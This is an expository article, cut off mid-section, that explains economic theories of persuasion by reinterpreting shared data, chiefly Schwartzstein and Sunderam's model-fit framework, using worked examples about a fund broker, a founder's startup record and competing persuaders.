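# Persuasion by supplying models and narratives that fit the observed data

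## Persuasion by interpreting data both sides can see

People often change what others believe and do by explaining facts that both can already see, without adding new ones. Economists call this model persuasion or narrative persuasion. Since the late 2010s, they have developed formal theories of how far an explanation can shift beliefs and when a false explanation is more persuasive than a true one. They have begun to test these theories in experiments.

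*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) opens with the example of an estate agent who says, "House prices in this neighborhood are high because of the schools." The buyer can look up the prices and the school results without help. The agent adds only the causal explanation, which gives the buyer a reason to pay the asking price. In this literature, the agent is the persuader, who offers an explanation and wants a particular decision, and the buyer is the receiver, who sees the data, hears the explanation and then acts. A sceptical friend might attribute the same prices to the park, or to the sort of neighbours who can afford to live there.

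*Do Better Schools Matter?* (Black, 1999) compared houses on either side of elementary school attendance boundaries, where the neighbourhood, taxes and school spending were much the same and only the school differed. Parents paid about 2.5% more for a house whose school had 5% higher test scores. According to an earlier report of the same study, that is roughly half the estimate from the usual statistical analysis of house prices. This gives the agent's claim some support, but a buyer who relied on the usual estimate would overvalue the schools by a factor of about two.

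The same thing happens wherever people argue over a shared record. Presidential candidates who do badly in the Iowa caucuses tell donors that New Hampshire is the contest that counts. Prosecution and defence lawyers argue for opposite conclusions from the same exhibits.

### How this differs from persuasion by information

Most economic theories of persuasion are about something else, namely a persuader who controls what the receiver gets to know.

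In cheap talk, the persuader has private knowledge and can say anything without penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a persuader whose interests differ from the receiver's will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies. Little (2023) points out in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that if the persuader wants the same action whatever the truth is, a rational receiver has no reason to listen.

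In disclosure models, the persuader can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found that buyers will then assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. A seller with mediocre news therefore does better to reveal it than to let buyers imagine something worse. The same reasoning then applies to the seller with slightly worse news, and so on until no seller gains by staying silent.

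In Bayesian persuasion, the persuader chooses which investigation to run but must report the result in full. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example, a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge knows this and convicts 60% of the time.

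These theories all assume a receiver who knows how to interpret whatever they receive, which gives the receiver some protection. As Little explains, a rational receiver's beliefs after hearing the message must on average equal the beliefs held before it, so persuading well in some cases means persuading badly in others. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the data are fixed and the persuader supplies a way of interpreting them, which removes this protection. A receiver who would have read the data correctly without help ends up worse off on average for having listened.

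Schwartzstein and Sunderam make two assumptions to explain why people accept an interpretation of the data from an interested party. The first is that people can judge an explanation once they hear it but cannot easily invent one, much as an audience can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write it. The second, more controversial assumption is that the receiver does not discount an explanation because of who offers it. They defend the second assumption with evidence that people underreact to their advisers' incentives, and they report that their main results hold in weaker form when the receiver is more suspicious.

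### Bayes' rule, and why fit is a natural test

The prosecutor's numbers are enough to show the arithmetic behind all this. The unknown fact that matters to the judge is whether the defendant is guilty; economists call it the state. The judge's probability of guilt before the investigation, 30%, is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the data in a given state: an incriminating report is certain if the defendant is guilty and has probability 3/7 if not. Bayes' rule combines these into the posterior, the probability of guilt once the report is in:

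$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{guilty}) \times P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{report})}$$

The top of the fraction is 1 × 0.3. The bottom is the chance of an incriminating report across all defendants, guilty and innocent, which is 0.3 + (0.7 × 3/7) = 0.6. The posterior is 0.3/0.6, or 50%, just enough to convict.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows for certain that investigations report three in seven innocent people as guilty. Suppose instead that the judge only assumes this figure, and that a defence lawyer speaks after the report has come in. The lawyer cannot change the report and does not dispute how common guilt is, but argues that such investigations report six in seven innocent people as guilty. If the judge accepts this, the denominator becomes 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, the posterior probability of guilt falls to one third, and the judge acquits. The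 lawyer has changed only the likelihood the judge uses. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use "model" to mean a complete set of likelihoods, covering every state and all the data that might have been observed. The default model is the one the judge would have used if the lawyer had said nothing.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver adopts whichever model gives the observed data the higher probability, averaged over the prior. This probability is the model's fit, and they liken the comparison to a "Bayesian hypothesis test". The report had a 60% chance of turning out as it did under the default model and a 90% chance under the lawyer's model, so the judge would adopt the lawyer's model.

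There is a good case for the rule. According to Joyce (2003), in *Bayes' theorem*, the central insight of Bayesian thinking about evidence is that data support a hypothesis whose truth would make them probable. A model is a hypothesis about where the data came from. One can also apply Bayes' rule to the models themselves. If the judge initially thought both equally plausible, the odds after the report are 90 to 60 in the lawyer's favour.

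The rule simplifies in two ways, however. With odds of 90 to 60, a careful judge would give the lawyer's model a weight of 60% and the default 40%, and arrive at a 40% probability of guilt. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver adopts the better-fitting model outright and arrives at 33%. The more serious problem is that the receiver starts by treating the two models as equally plausible, even though the lawyer proposed his after seeing the report. A less scrupulous lawyer could have said that these investigations come out against everybody, a model that fits perfectly because it makes the report certain. Someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find an explanation that makes it look inevitable, and a receiver who judges by fit doesn't correct for that advantage. Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge this, but note that even experimental economists only recently began registering their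 hypotheses in advance, so we can hardly expect house buyers to be more careful. They also mention writers who doubt that people *should* find a good fit persuasive, but they see little dispute that people do.

### Causal graphs

The estate agent makes a claim about what causes what and, unlike the lawyer, never mentions a probability. For causal claims, economists have borrowed another tool, the causal graph, from an approach the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain that an arrow from schools to house prices means that intervening to change only the schools may change the prices. The arrow does not specify by how much or in which direction.

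Despite the ban on loops, a model can represent two variables that affect each other, usually by giving each one a date. For example, good schools may raise prices, and high prices may bring in families whose children do well at school. With dated variables, this year's schools affect next year's prices, which affect schools the year after.

Three variables are enough to show most of what matters for persuasion. In a chain, one variable affects another only through a third. For example, better schools draw more buyers, and more buyers push up prices. If nothing else links school quality to prices, then among places with the same number of buyers, school quality doesn't help predict the price.

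A confounder is a common cause of two things. A neighbourhood's wealth, for example, may raise both test scores and house prices, so that the two rise together although neither affects the other. The link would then disappear among neighbourhoods of equal wealth. Black's comparison across attendance lines was a way to remove such confounders.

A collider is the reverse, a variable that two others both cause. Ambuehl and colleagues use the example of admission to a university that accepts students either for their ability or because their parents have made donations. Even if ability and family wealth are unrelated in the general population, looking only at admitted students creates a correlation between them. A student with rich parents may have been admitted because of a donation, and so is on average less able than a classmate without rich parents.

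These patterns cannot always be distinguished from observational data alone. In both the chain and the confounder, the two outer variables are correlated until the middle one is held fixed, so telling the two graphs apart requires an intervention, however much observational data is available. The collider can be identified from observation because its outer variables are unrelated until the middle one is held fixed. In general, two graphs imply the same pattern of correlations if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and contain the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes have no arrow between them.

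Data on only two variables rule out even fewer explanations. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) uses the undisputed correlation between education and wages as an example. Schooling might raise pay, people heading for well-paid careers might get more schooling, or ability might affect both. All three causal graphs fit the correlation, so a persuader can choose whichever suits their purpose.

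### Two formal traditions and three ways to choose

Economists began studying stories rather late. Robert Shiller made them the theme of a presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2017, which appeared as a working paper, Shiller (2017), *Narrative Economics*. He was interested in how stories spread and proposed studying this with models from epidemiology. He did not formally define a narrative, and there is still no agreed definition. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, suggest "a causal explanation that makes sense of a collection of events", which is roughly what the different uses of the word have in common. Two ways of making the idea precise have become popular.

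The older approach uses causal graphs. Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (working paper 2014, published 2016) brought Pearl's causal graphs into economics to describe people who get causes wrong. In one example, a patient takes a medicine that has no effect on the disease. Both the medicine and better health raise the level of a certain chemical in the blood, which makes the chemical a collider. The patient has one arrow backwards and believes that the chemical improves health. Stopping the medicine would lower the chemical, so the patient expects to get worse without it and keeps taking it if the side effects are bearable. Economists call a graph like the patient's misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the process that produced the data.

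No one is trying to persuade the patient in Spiegler's example, but *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) applies the idea to politics, where rival camps offer the public competing causal graphs. In one of the paper's examples, the graph shows trade policy affecting imports from China, which in turn affect manufacturing jobs at home. Protection is correlated with lower imports, and lower imports with more jobs, so the graph can be used to argue for protection. But if new technology drives the changes in both imports and jobs, that argument is wrong, even though every correlation it relies on is real.

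Schwartzstein and Sunderam's working paper of July 2019 began the other tradition, in which a narrative is a model, meaning a claim about how likely the data were in each state. Their receiver has a limited record that partly reflects luck, and a persuader can present the luck as a pattern. In the causal-graph tradition, by contrast, the receiver usually has enough data to know the relevant correlations exactly, and the mistake lies in how the graph joins them.

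For a persuader, the more important difference is how the receiver chooses among competing explanations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver chooses the one that best fits the data, while Eliaz and Spiegler's public adopts the narrative, and the policy attached to it, that promises the most agreeable future. Eliaz and Spiegler argue that a single voter has almost no influence on policy and so loses almost nothing by believing something pleasant. That is reasonable for voters, but it applies less well to someone about to sign a mortgage.

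Burkovskaya and Starkov model a receiver who checks whether an explanation is consistent with the data. A naive receiver accepts any causal graph that the known correlations do not contradict, and so will believe that one thing causes another whenever the two are correlated. A sophisticated receiver accepts a graph only once the data have ruled out every rival. The persuader can also decide which other variables the receiver sees.

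The estate agent would need a different approach for each of these buyers. A buyer who judges explanations by fit will check whether the schools make local prices less surprising than the buyer's own explanation does. A hopeful buyer will prefer whichever story has the house gaining value. A sophisticated buyer will agree that good schools and high prices go together, but will conclude nothing more without data on another variable, such as which side of the school attendance line each house is on.

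## One broker and one good year: how fit limits a change of belief

A receiver who judges explanations by fit has some protection against persuaders, because an explanation that makes the known facts look unlikely will not persuade the receiver. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use an example about an investment fund to show how much protection this gives.

Pat is considering a fund whose manager picks shares. The fund is good if it will earn more than a cheap fund that tracks the market, and bad if it will earn less. Pat's prior probability that it is good is 20%. This is realistic, because in a 2019 count that Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite, 24% of such funds had beaten their benchmarks over ten years. Pat will invest if the probability reaches 50%, and a broker has a financial interest in raising it to that level. The fund's returns were high last year. The broker can interpret this however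 she likes, but Pat does not believe that anything else about the fund, such as its manager's education, helps to predict returns.

Pat's default model is that a good fund has a high year with probability 75% and a bad fund with probability 25%. The fit of this model is the probability it gives to a high year, (0.75 × 0.2) + (0.25 × 0.8) = 35%. Good funds contribute 15 of those 35 percentage points, so the posterior probability that this fund is good is 15/35, or 43%, and without the broker Pat keeps his money.

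The broker might claim that high returns prove the fund is good, because good funds always have high years and bad funds never do. If Pat accepted this, he would be certain the fund is good. But high years would then be exactly as rare as good funds, so this model has a fit of only 20%. Pat's own model fits last year's high return better, so he rejects the broker's as too good to be true.

She does better if she still claims that good funds always have high years but admits that bad funds have them with probability *x*. The fit is then 0.2 + 0.8*x*, which reaches 35% when *x* is 18.75%. The theory assumes that Pat adopts her model when it fits as well as his own, so he does. His posterior probability that the fund is good becomes 20/35, or 57%, and he invests.

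| Explanation of the high year | Probability if the fund is good | Probability if the fund is bad | Fit | Posterior that the fund is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's default | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| High returns prove the fund is good | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| The broker's best model | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
| Every fund had a high year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The explanation in the last row fits the data perfectly but doesn't help the broker. If every fund was bound to have a high year, Pat learns nothing from seeing one, so he stays at his prior.

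If Pat had started with a prior of 10%, no explanation would have persuaded him to invest. His default model would have had a fit of 30%, so even the most persuasive model that fit as well would have raised his belief only to 10/30, or 33%. By the same calculation, the broker can change his decision only if his prior is between one in six and 25%. At 25% or more he invests without her help, and below one in six nothing she can say about last year is enough.

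### The trade-off between fit and movement

Schwartzstein and Sunderam put the general principle in a few words: "better-fitting models induce less movement in receivers' beliefs." They measure movement by dividing each state's posterior by its prior and taking the largest result. To bring Pat from 20% to 50%, the broker must multiply the probability of a good fund by 2.5, while the probability of a bad fund shrinks from 80% to 50%. The movement is therefore 2.5. Their Lemma 1 gives the best fit that any model can have if it produces a particular posterior:

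$$\text{Maximum fit} = \frac{1}{\text{Movement}}$$

For Pat this is 1/2.5, or 40%. His default model has a fit of 35%, which leaves the broker just enough room.

The proof takes a few lines. Write *K* for the fit of a model that produces the posterior the broker wants. *K* is the bottom of the fraction in Bayes' rule, and rearranging the rule gives the likelihood the model must contain:

$$P(\text{data} \mid \text{state}) = K \times \frac{\text{posterior of the state}}{\text{prior of the state}}$$

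A likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so *K* cannot exceed the prior divided by the posterior in any state. This limit is tightest in the state whose probability has grown by the largest factor, and that factor is the movement. Nothing else restricts *K*, so its maximum is 1 divided by the movement.

Proposition 1 turns this into a limit on what a persuader can achieve. A persuader can induce a target belief if and only if, for every state,

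$$\text{posterior of the state} \leq \frac{\text{prior of the state}}{\text{fit of the default model}}$$

No persuader can exceed this limit, because the likelihood is at most 1 and the winning model must fit at least as well as the default. A persuader can reach any belief within the limit by taking the likelihoods from the formula above and setting *K* equal to the default's fit, which produces a tie.

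The limit on Pat's belief that the fund is good is 0.2/0.35, the 57% that the broker achieved. The limit for a bad fund is 0.8/0.35, which is more than 1 and so has no effect. Someone selling a rival product could tell Pat that only bad funds have years like that, because only reckless managers take the necessary risks. This explanation has a fit of 80% and would leave him certain that the fund is bad. A persuader loses little fit by pushing people further in the direction they already lean.

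The limit applies to honest persuaders too. If high years really occurred only in good funds, a broker who told Pat so would fail to convince him, because Pat already thinks high years are more common than that. In most cases this caution serves people well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody could convince a spectator that the shot shows he is the next LeBron James, because players make free throws all the time and very few are as good as James.

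The "if" half of Proposition 1 depends on the receiver being what Schwartzstein and Sunderam call maximally open to persuasion. Such a receiver will consider every possible set of likelihoods and reject a model only if it fits worse than the default. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but use the assumption to isolate what the requirement of fit rules out. Real people also dismiss some explanations without considering how well they fit, so a persuader may be unable to move their beliefs as far as the limit allows.

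The theory lets the broker offer Pat a new interpretation of last year's returns, but it does not let her dispute his prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show in their *Online Appendix* that without this restriction, the limit on how far she can change his belief disappears. She could say that nearly all funds are good and that last year's result was inevitable, which fits the data perfectly and leads to whatever belief she likes. They defend the restriction by arguing that people usually know something about a question before anyone interprets the data for them. They concede that this may not hold in some laboratory experiments, where participants have thought too little about the problem to have a real prior.

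Knowing exactly how common high years are would not help Pat. Suppose he knew the figure was 35% and rejected any model that implied a different one. The broker's best model implies 35%, so it would pass this test. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) studies receivers with this kind of knowledge and finds the same limit when the persuader speaks after the news.

### When people are easy to persuade

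According to Proposition 1, how far a persuader can move people depends on both what they currently believe and how well their default model fits the data. Suppose Pat had thought that 90% of good funds and 30% of bad ones have high years. The ratio is still three to one, so he would still put the probability of a good fund at 43%. But this default has a fit of 42%, which lowers the limit on his belief to 48%, too low for the broker to make the sale. Two investors can hold the same opinion of a fund on the same evidence, and a broker may be able to persuade only the one who found the evidence more surprising.

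In a variation by Schwartzstein and Sunderam, returns can be low, high or very high, and last year's were very high. Pat's default model is that 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones do this well. The ratio is still three to one, so he again puts the chance that the fund is good at 43%, but the model's fit is only 7%. The claim that only good funds do this well, which failed before with a fit of 20%, now fits better than his default, so he accepts it and becomes certain that the fund is good.

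By Pat's own reckoning, a very high return is no better as evidence than a high one. It is less probable only because it is a narrower description of what happened. The broker can build the extra detail into her model, so its fit need not fall in the same way. A persuader can therefore change beliefs further just by describing the data in more detail.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people who have no idea what to make of the data, such as a patient looking at a page of test results, will accept any model they are willing to consider. This can be good for them, since a doctor's slanted reading of the results may still be better than none. At the other extreme, someone whose default makes the data certain cannot change their beliefs at all, even if that default is wrong, because the limit for every state is then its prior. Academics find it hard to convince investors that share prices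 are unpredictable, for example, because many investors see patterns that seem to explain past prices very well.

Most cases lie in between, and much depends on how random the data are. People listen to theories about the stock market because it often puzzles them, but nobody needs a theory of why the sun rose this morning. Someone who wants to claim that global warming has paused has a better opportunity after an unusually cold month than after a warm one, because people who believe the planet is warming find a cold month harder to explain. The range of explanations people will consider also varies. They will entertain almost any claim about how a food affects the risk of death, but hardly anyone would believe that growing older reduces it.

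### More data can help the persuader

A longer record would not necessarily protect Pat. Suppose he has five years of returns, all of them low, and thinks that each year's result is independent once the fund's quality is given. His default model then puts the probability that the fund is good at about one in a thousand. But even bad funds usually have at least one high year in five, so the model gives this exact record a probability of only 19%. The broker tells him that the best managers always go through five lean years before their ideas pay off, and that bad managers never have such a run. Her model fits slightly better, at 20%, so Pat adopts it and becomes certain that the fund is good.

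No sensible investor would fall for this, so the assumption of maximal openness matters a great deal. But the mechanism is general. Each additional year makes the exact record less probable under the default model, whatever the results are. As the default's fit falls towards zero, the limit in Proposition 1 rises until it no longer excludes anything.

Pat could protect himself by refusing to reinterpret those years. If he treats the five low years as settled evidence and lets the broker interpret only a sixth, high year, she cannot raise his belief above half of one per cent.

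Proposition 2 states both effects for data with an unambiguous part, which the receiver reads correctly and will not reinterpret, and an ambiguous part, which is fully open to interpretation. If the ambiguous data stay fixed while the unambiguous data accumulate, any given belief other than certainty in the truth eventually becomes impossible for the persuader to induce. With enough ambiguous data and a fixed set of unambiguous data, the persuader can induce any belief about the states that the unambiguous data have not ruled out.

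Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with candidates for the American presidency. Candidates and their opponents can interpret a long career in many ways, but they can't dispute that a 29-year-old is ineligible, because the Constitution sets a minimum age of 35. Publishing more data about a fund or a politician therefore protects people only if they already know how to interpret it.

### Explanations people could not have found themselves

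Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that Pat can compare two explanations but never thinks of a third. Research on how hard it is to find a good explanation for facts one already has partly justifies this assumption.

Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Fact-Free Learning*, point out that everyone knew about wheels and suitcases long before anyone put them together, and that the idea then seemed obvious. They also describe a conversation in which Ann thinks Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name a war between two democracies. She can come up with only 1812, and decides that Russia may not be so dangerous. Bob has given her no new facts, only a pattern in facts she already had. (Russia has since invaded Ukraine, so he may have talked her out of the better opinion.)

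To show why people miss such patterns, Aragones and colleagues consider someone looking for a few variables that together explain most of the variation in another. Finding the best 13 out of 100 candidates by trying every combination means running about 7 quadrillion regressions, which would take more than 22 years at ten million a second. They prove that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but a fast method for finding answers would also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

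Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, applies the same idea to persuasion. A persuader has a list of facts, each of which rules out some possibilities, and wants to select facts that will raise the receiver's belief in some claim above a threshold. Checking a selection requires calculating only one conditional probability, but finding a selection that works is NP-complete. The search is hard because each fact changes the significance of the others. A fact that rules out a possibility damaging to the persuader's case may also rule out one that supports it, so the persuader has to remove the damaging possibilities without losing too many of the helpful ones.

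The printed proof mistakenly treats a group of sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The theorem is still true, because one can translate set cover, another standard NP-complete problem, into the persuader's problem. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether a given number of sets is enough to include every item on a list.

Wojtowicz argues that the gap between finding and checking helps explain why people accept explanations from others even when all the facts are public. That seems right for a trial with hundreds of exhibits. It is less convincing for Pat, since the broker's best model follows from one line of arithmetic that Pat could have done himself. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz notes that others are easy. For example, anyone who wants to make an average look high can pick out the highest numbers. Wojtowicz also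 remarks that the computation needed to persuade can grow exponentially with the number of facts, but NP-completeness doesn't establish that.

The receiver's ability to check an explanation is also limited. Pat can check that the broker's explanation fits better than his own, but he would have to search for others himself to check that none fits better still. Otherwise, he knows only that the one he accepts fits best among those he has heard.

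He might hear more explanations by talking to friends. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2022), in *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, study people who exchange explanations and adopt whichever best fits the data. In many networks, this leaves their beliefs closer to their priors than before they talked, as the trade-off between fit and movement would suggest.

### A more careful receiver

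Pat initially treats the broker's explanation and his own as equally plausible. Schwartzstein and Sunderam reason that people cannot have a prior probability for an explanation they have never thought of. They accept that people may find an explanation implausible once they hear it, and suggest that weighting each model could adjust for this. In Pat's case, a small adjustment would be enough to prevent the sale. A model that brings him to 50% can have a fit of at most 40%, against 35% for his default, so the sale fails if he considers the broker's model less than seven eighths as plausible as his own.

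Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that an explanation does not fit better just because it has more unknowns. Their example is an entrepreneur who has failed twice and whose chance of success could have been anything from 0 to 1. If the same unknown chance applied both times, two failures had a probability of one third. If each attempt had its own unknown chance, which is the more complicated model, the probability was only one quarter. Extra unknowns improve fit when someone fills in their values after seeing the results.

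Pat also ignores the broker's motives. In an extension, Schwartzstein and Sunderam let the receiver discount a model's fit by some percentage whenever that model suits the persuader best. In the original fund example, any discount above 12.5% stops the sale. After the very high year, the discount would have to exceed 82.5%. Scepticism works well when the data are mildly surprising, but much less well when they leave people puzzled.

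Too much scepticism can also do harm, because a person who is too distrustful of salespeople will turn away even one whose product works. If Pat discounted the broker's models by 65% in the original example, she could convince him only that last year's return means nothing.

Another simplification is that Pat adopts one model and discards the other. *Weighting Models*, an experimental study of how people combine models, reports that theoretical work in this tradition generally assumes the same. In the earlier court example, the lawyer's argument had less effect when the judge averaged the two models, weighted by fit. Averaging by Schwartzstein and Sunderam's formula has the opposite effect on Pat, whom the broker can now bring to 64% instead of 57%. She does it with the claim he previously rejected, that high returns prove the fund is good. That claim has a fit of 20%, against 35% for his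 default, so it gets a weight of 36%. Because it treats the fund as certain to be good, that weight is enough to raise the average a lot. After the very high year, averaging protects him, because his default keeps some weight and he stops at 85%. With a prior of 10% and an ordinary high year, he reaches only 44% and still does not invest.

None of these extensions removes the assumption that Schwartzstein and Sunderam call crucial, that receivers don't allow for the persuader's freedom to choose a model after seeing the data. They point out that a full correction is hard even for researchers. But a rough one is sometimes easy. Five years of high or low returns can produce 32 different records, and the broker could have claimed that any one of them is the mark of a good fund. If Pat realised this and divided his initial confidence equally among the 32 claims, the fit of the one he heard would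 count for 20%/32, or about 0.6%, and he would keep his default model, which has a fit of 19%.

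## A founder's record: false stories against the truth and against rivals

Pat compared the broker's explanation only with his own, which might have been wrong. An obvious remedy is to make sure people also hear the correct explanation, perhaps from a regulator or a consumer group. To see how well this works, Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider an investor who already uses the true model when a persuader approaches him.

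An investor is deciding whether to back a founder's sixth startup. Her first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, she has the same chance of success, θ, every time. The investor doesn't know θ. Before looking at her record, he considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so he would give the sixth startup a 50% chance of success.

For a given θ, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is (1 − θ)²θ³. Averaging this over all values of θ gives the fit of the true model:

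$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

The same integral with one more success, ∫(1 − θ)²θ⁴dθ, is 1/105. The probability that a founder with this record succeeds again is 1/105 divided by 1/60, which is 4/7, or 57%.

The persuader, who could be the founder herself, wants a higher number. She says that the failures taught her the business and that only the last three startups count. Formally, she claims that her chance of success was drawn afresh after the second failure. The two parts of the record then have separate probabilities, which multiply:

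$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 8.3\%$$

The probability of three successes in a row is 1/4, and the probability of four in a row is 1/5, so the predicted chance of a fourth success after three is 4/5, or 80%. The false story fits the record five times as well as the truth, and the investor adopts it.

She could have placed the change elsewhere. The same arithmetic gives the alternatives:

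| Startups that count | Fit | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All five (the truth) | 1.7% | 57% |
| The last four | 2.5% | 67% |
| The last three | 8.3% | 80% |
| The last two | 2.8% | 75% |
| Only the last | 1.7% | 67% |

The most flattering version also fits best, and hindsight is only part of the reason. If the investor spread his confidence evenly over the four possible dates for a change, the claim that something changed would still have an average fit of 3.8%, more than twice that of the truth. The record does look like that of someone who improved. But a founder who never changes will sometimes produce such a record by luck, and the persuader will want to discuss it when that happens.

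### What the truth can rule out

Suppose now that the investor will consider any model. Corollary 1 is the limit from the fund example with the true model as the default: the persuader can multiply the probability of any state by at most 1 divided by the true model's fit. Here the limit is a factor of 60. To get the highest prediction, she concentrates all the investor's belief on the top sixtieth of the range, from 59/60 to 1, where the average is 99%. Her story is that founders of this quality always fail twice and then succeed three times, and that no other founders ever do. This story fits as well as the truth, and the theory assumes that the investor adopts the persuader's model when the two fit equally well.

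The limit depends only on how improbable the record was, so the persuader can do more with the mixed record than with a perfect one, at least with an investor this credulous. Five successes in a row have a fit of 1/6 under the true model, which predicts a sixth success at 86%, and she can raise that forecast only to 92%. The 80% story is the one to worry about in practice, because people tell such stories and investors believe them.

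Random data favour false stories because the true model has to spread probability over everything that could have happened. If a founder is known to have a one-half chance of success with each startup, each of the 32 possible records of five startups has a probability of about 3%, and nobody can honestly claim a higher probability for the one that occurred. A persuader who speaks after the outcome is known has to explain only the record that occurred.

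Schwartzstein and Sunderam check this with simulations in their *Online Appendix*. In each simulation, a coin is tossed 100 times, and a persuader claims that only the most recent tosses matter. Her story competes with the truth. They run this 5,000 times for each of 40 values of the coin's true chance of heads. Hearing the truth helps receivers when heads are rare, because it stops the persuader from pointing to a very short run of heads, but it helps little when the chance of heads is middling or high. Longer records make the average exaggeration worse, since they contain more places to start counting, but the exaggeration fades with length if the persuader may discard only the first one, two or three tosses.

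Schwartzstein and Sunderam also apply the theory to the bestseller *Good to Great* (2001), for which the management writer Jim Collins picked 11 companies that had enjoyed 15 exceptional years on the stock market and looked for what set them apart. Their returns had averaged about 6% a year before the date when Collins says each made its leap, and about 23% afterwards. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a leap at that date fits these returns over eight times better than a constant average does. In the roughly 20 years after the period Collins studied, the companies earned about 5% a year. With those years included, the leap fits 23% worse than the constant average. Two of the companies, Circuit City and Fannie Mae, failed, but the book was still selling well in 2017.

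Even the original comparison favors Collins more than it should, because he chose the companies for their 15 good years. Any group chosen that way will seem to have made a leap.

### Rivals with opposite aims

In January 2019, an investment advice firm told clients to buy Amazon shares because the price was close to a "support" level, from which it should rise. Another analyst looked at the same prices, saw a pattern called "head and shoulders", and recommended betting on a fall. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that the first story makes the price path more than four times as probable as a random walk does, largely because the adviser could choose the levels after seeing the prices. They suspect the second story would also fit the prices better than a random walk.

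To study such contests, they let several persuaders each offer a model, and the receiver adopts whichever fits best. They look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no persuader could do better by switching to another model while the others keep theirs. Proposition 3 covers receivers who are maximally open to persuasion. A belief can be the outcome of an equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

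- Some model that leads to the belief fits at least as well as the default.
- No persuader prefers a different belief that a better-fitting model could support.

Because the best possible fit is 1 divided by the movement, the second condition means that any belief a persuader would prefer must lie at least as far from the prior. This favors a persuader who wants the receiver's belief to stay near the prior.

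Suppose a seller of cheap index funds joins Pat and the broker. The broker wants Pat to be as confident in her fund as possible, and the index seller wants the opposite. In the theory they choose their models simultaneously, but the competition is easier to follow if they take turns. The broker starts with her best model, which fits at 35% and brings Pat's confidence in the fund to 57%. The index seller replies that only bad funds have years like that, which fits at 80% and leaves Pat certain that the fund is bad. The broker then says that all good funds and 80% of bad ones have such years, which fits at 84% and raises his confidence to 24%. The index seller says that all bad funds and half of good ones have them, which fits at 90% and lowers it to 11%.

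Each reply has to make last year's return less surprising than the previous one did. The argument can end only when somebody claims that every fund was bound to have a high year. That model has a fit of 100%, so no other model can fit better. It leaves Pat at 20%, which is what he believed before he saw the evidence and heard two professionals argue about it.

Proposition 4 generalizes this. If one persuader always wants the receiver's estimate higher and another always wants it lower, the prior is the only equilibrium belief. The investor in the founder example would go back to 50%.

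Corollary 2 shows that with two or more persuaders, the prior is always *an* equilibrium belief, because once one persuader claims the data were inevitable, no other can offer a better fit. This holds even for two brokers who both want Pat to be optimistic. For them, every belief from 20% to 57% is also an equilibrium, and it is hard to see why they would settle for 20%. Adding persuaders changes nothing if the prior is already the only equilibrium belief, but it can stop the correct belief from being an equilibrium.

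Competition can still bring people closer to the truth. One persuader could move the founder's investor to 99%, while two opposed persuaders leave him at 50%, much nearer to the correct 57%. He ended up close because the record contained so little information. If Pat's prior had been 30%, a high year, read correctly, would have raised it to 56%, and he should have invested. The index seller's story that such years always happen would keep him at 30% and out of the fund. In this kind of competition, the receiver loses whatever benefit the data would have given him.

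The return to the prior also depends on which claims people will consider. If the founder's investor will consider only claims about which startups count, a pessimist has no good reply to "only the last three". Even the claim that the sixth startup is a fresh start, unrelated to the first five, has a fit of 1.7%, so the investor stays at 80% despite the competition. In the coin simulations, where persuaders could make only claims of this kind, competition pulled beliefs towards 50% but not all the way.

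Competition neutralises only evidence that is open to interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that this can make people overreact to the rest. If a company's poor earnings are beyond dispute but rival analysts explain away a run of gains in its share price, investors will become too pessimistic.

The data are fixed in all of this. Burkovskaya and Starkov argue that if each persuader could also reveal new evidence, the receiver might switch sides indefinitely, because every new fact would make the current story fit less well and make room for another.

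### An honest adviser who bends the truth

Now suppose that Pat's default model is true, so 43% is the correct belief, and that an honest adviser wants him to hold it. The adviser can repeat the true model, but the broker's best model fits just as well and wins the tie. The adviser can do better with a model that is false:

| Explanation of the high year | Probability if the fund is good | Probability if the fund is bad | Fit | Belief that the fund is good |
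|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| Broker's best-fitting case for investing | 100% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
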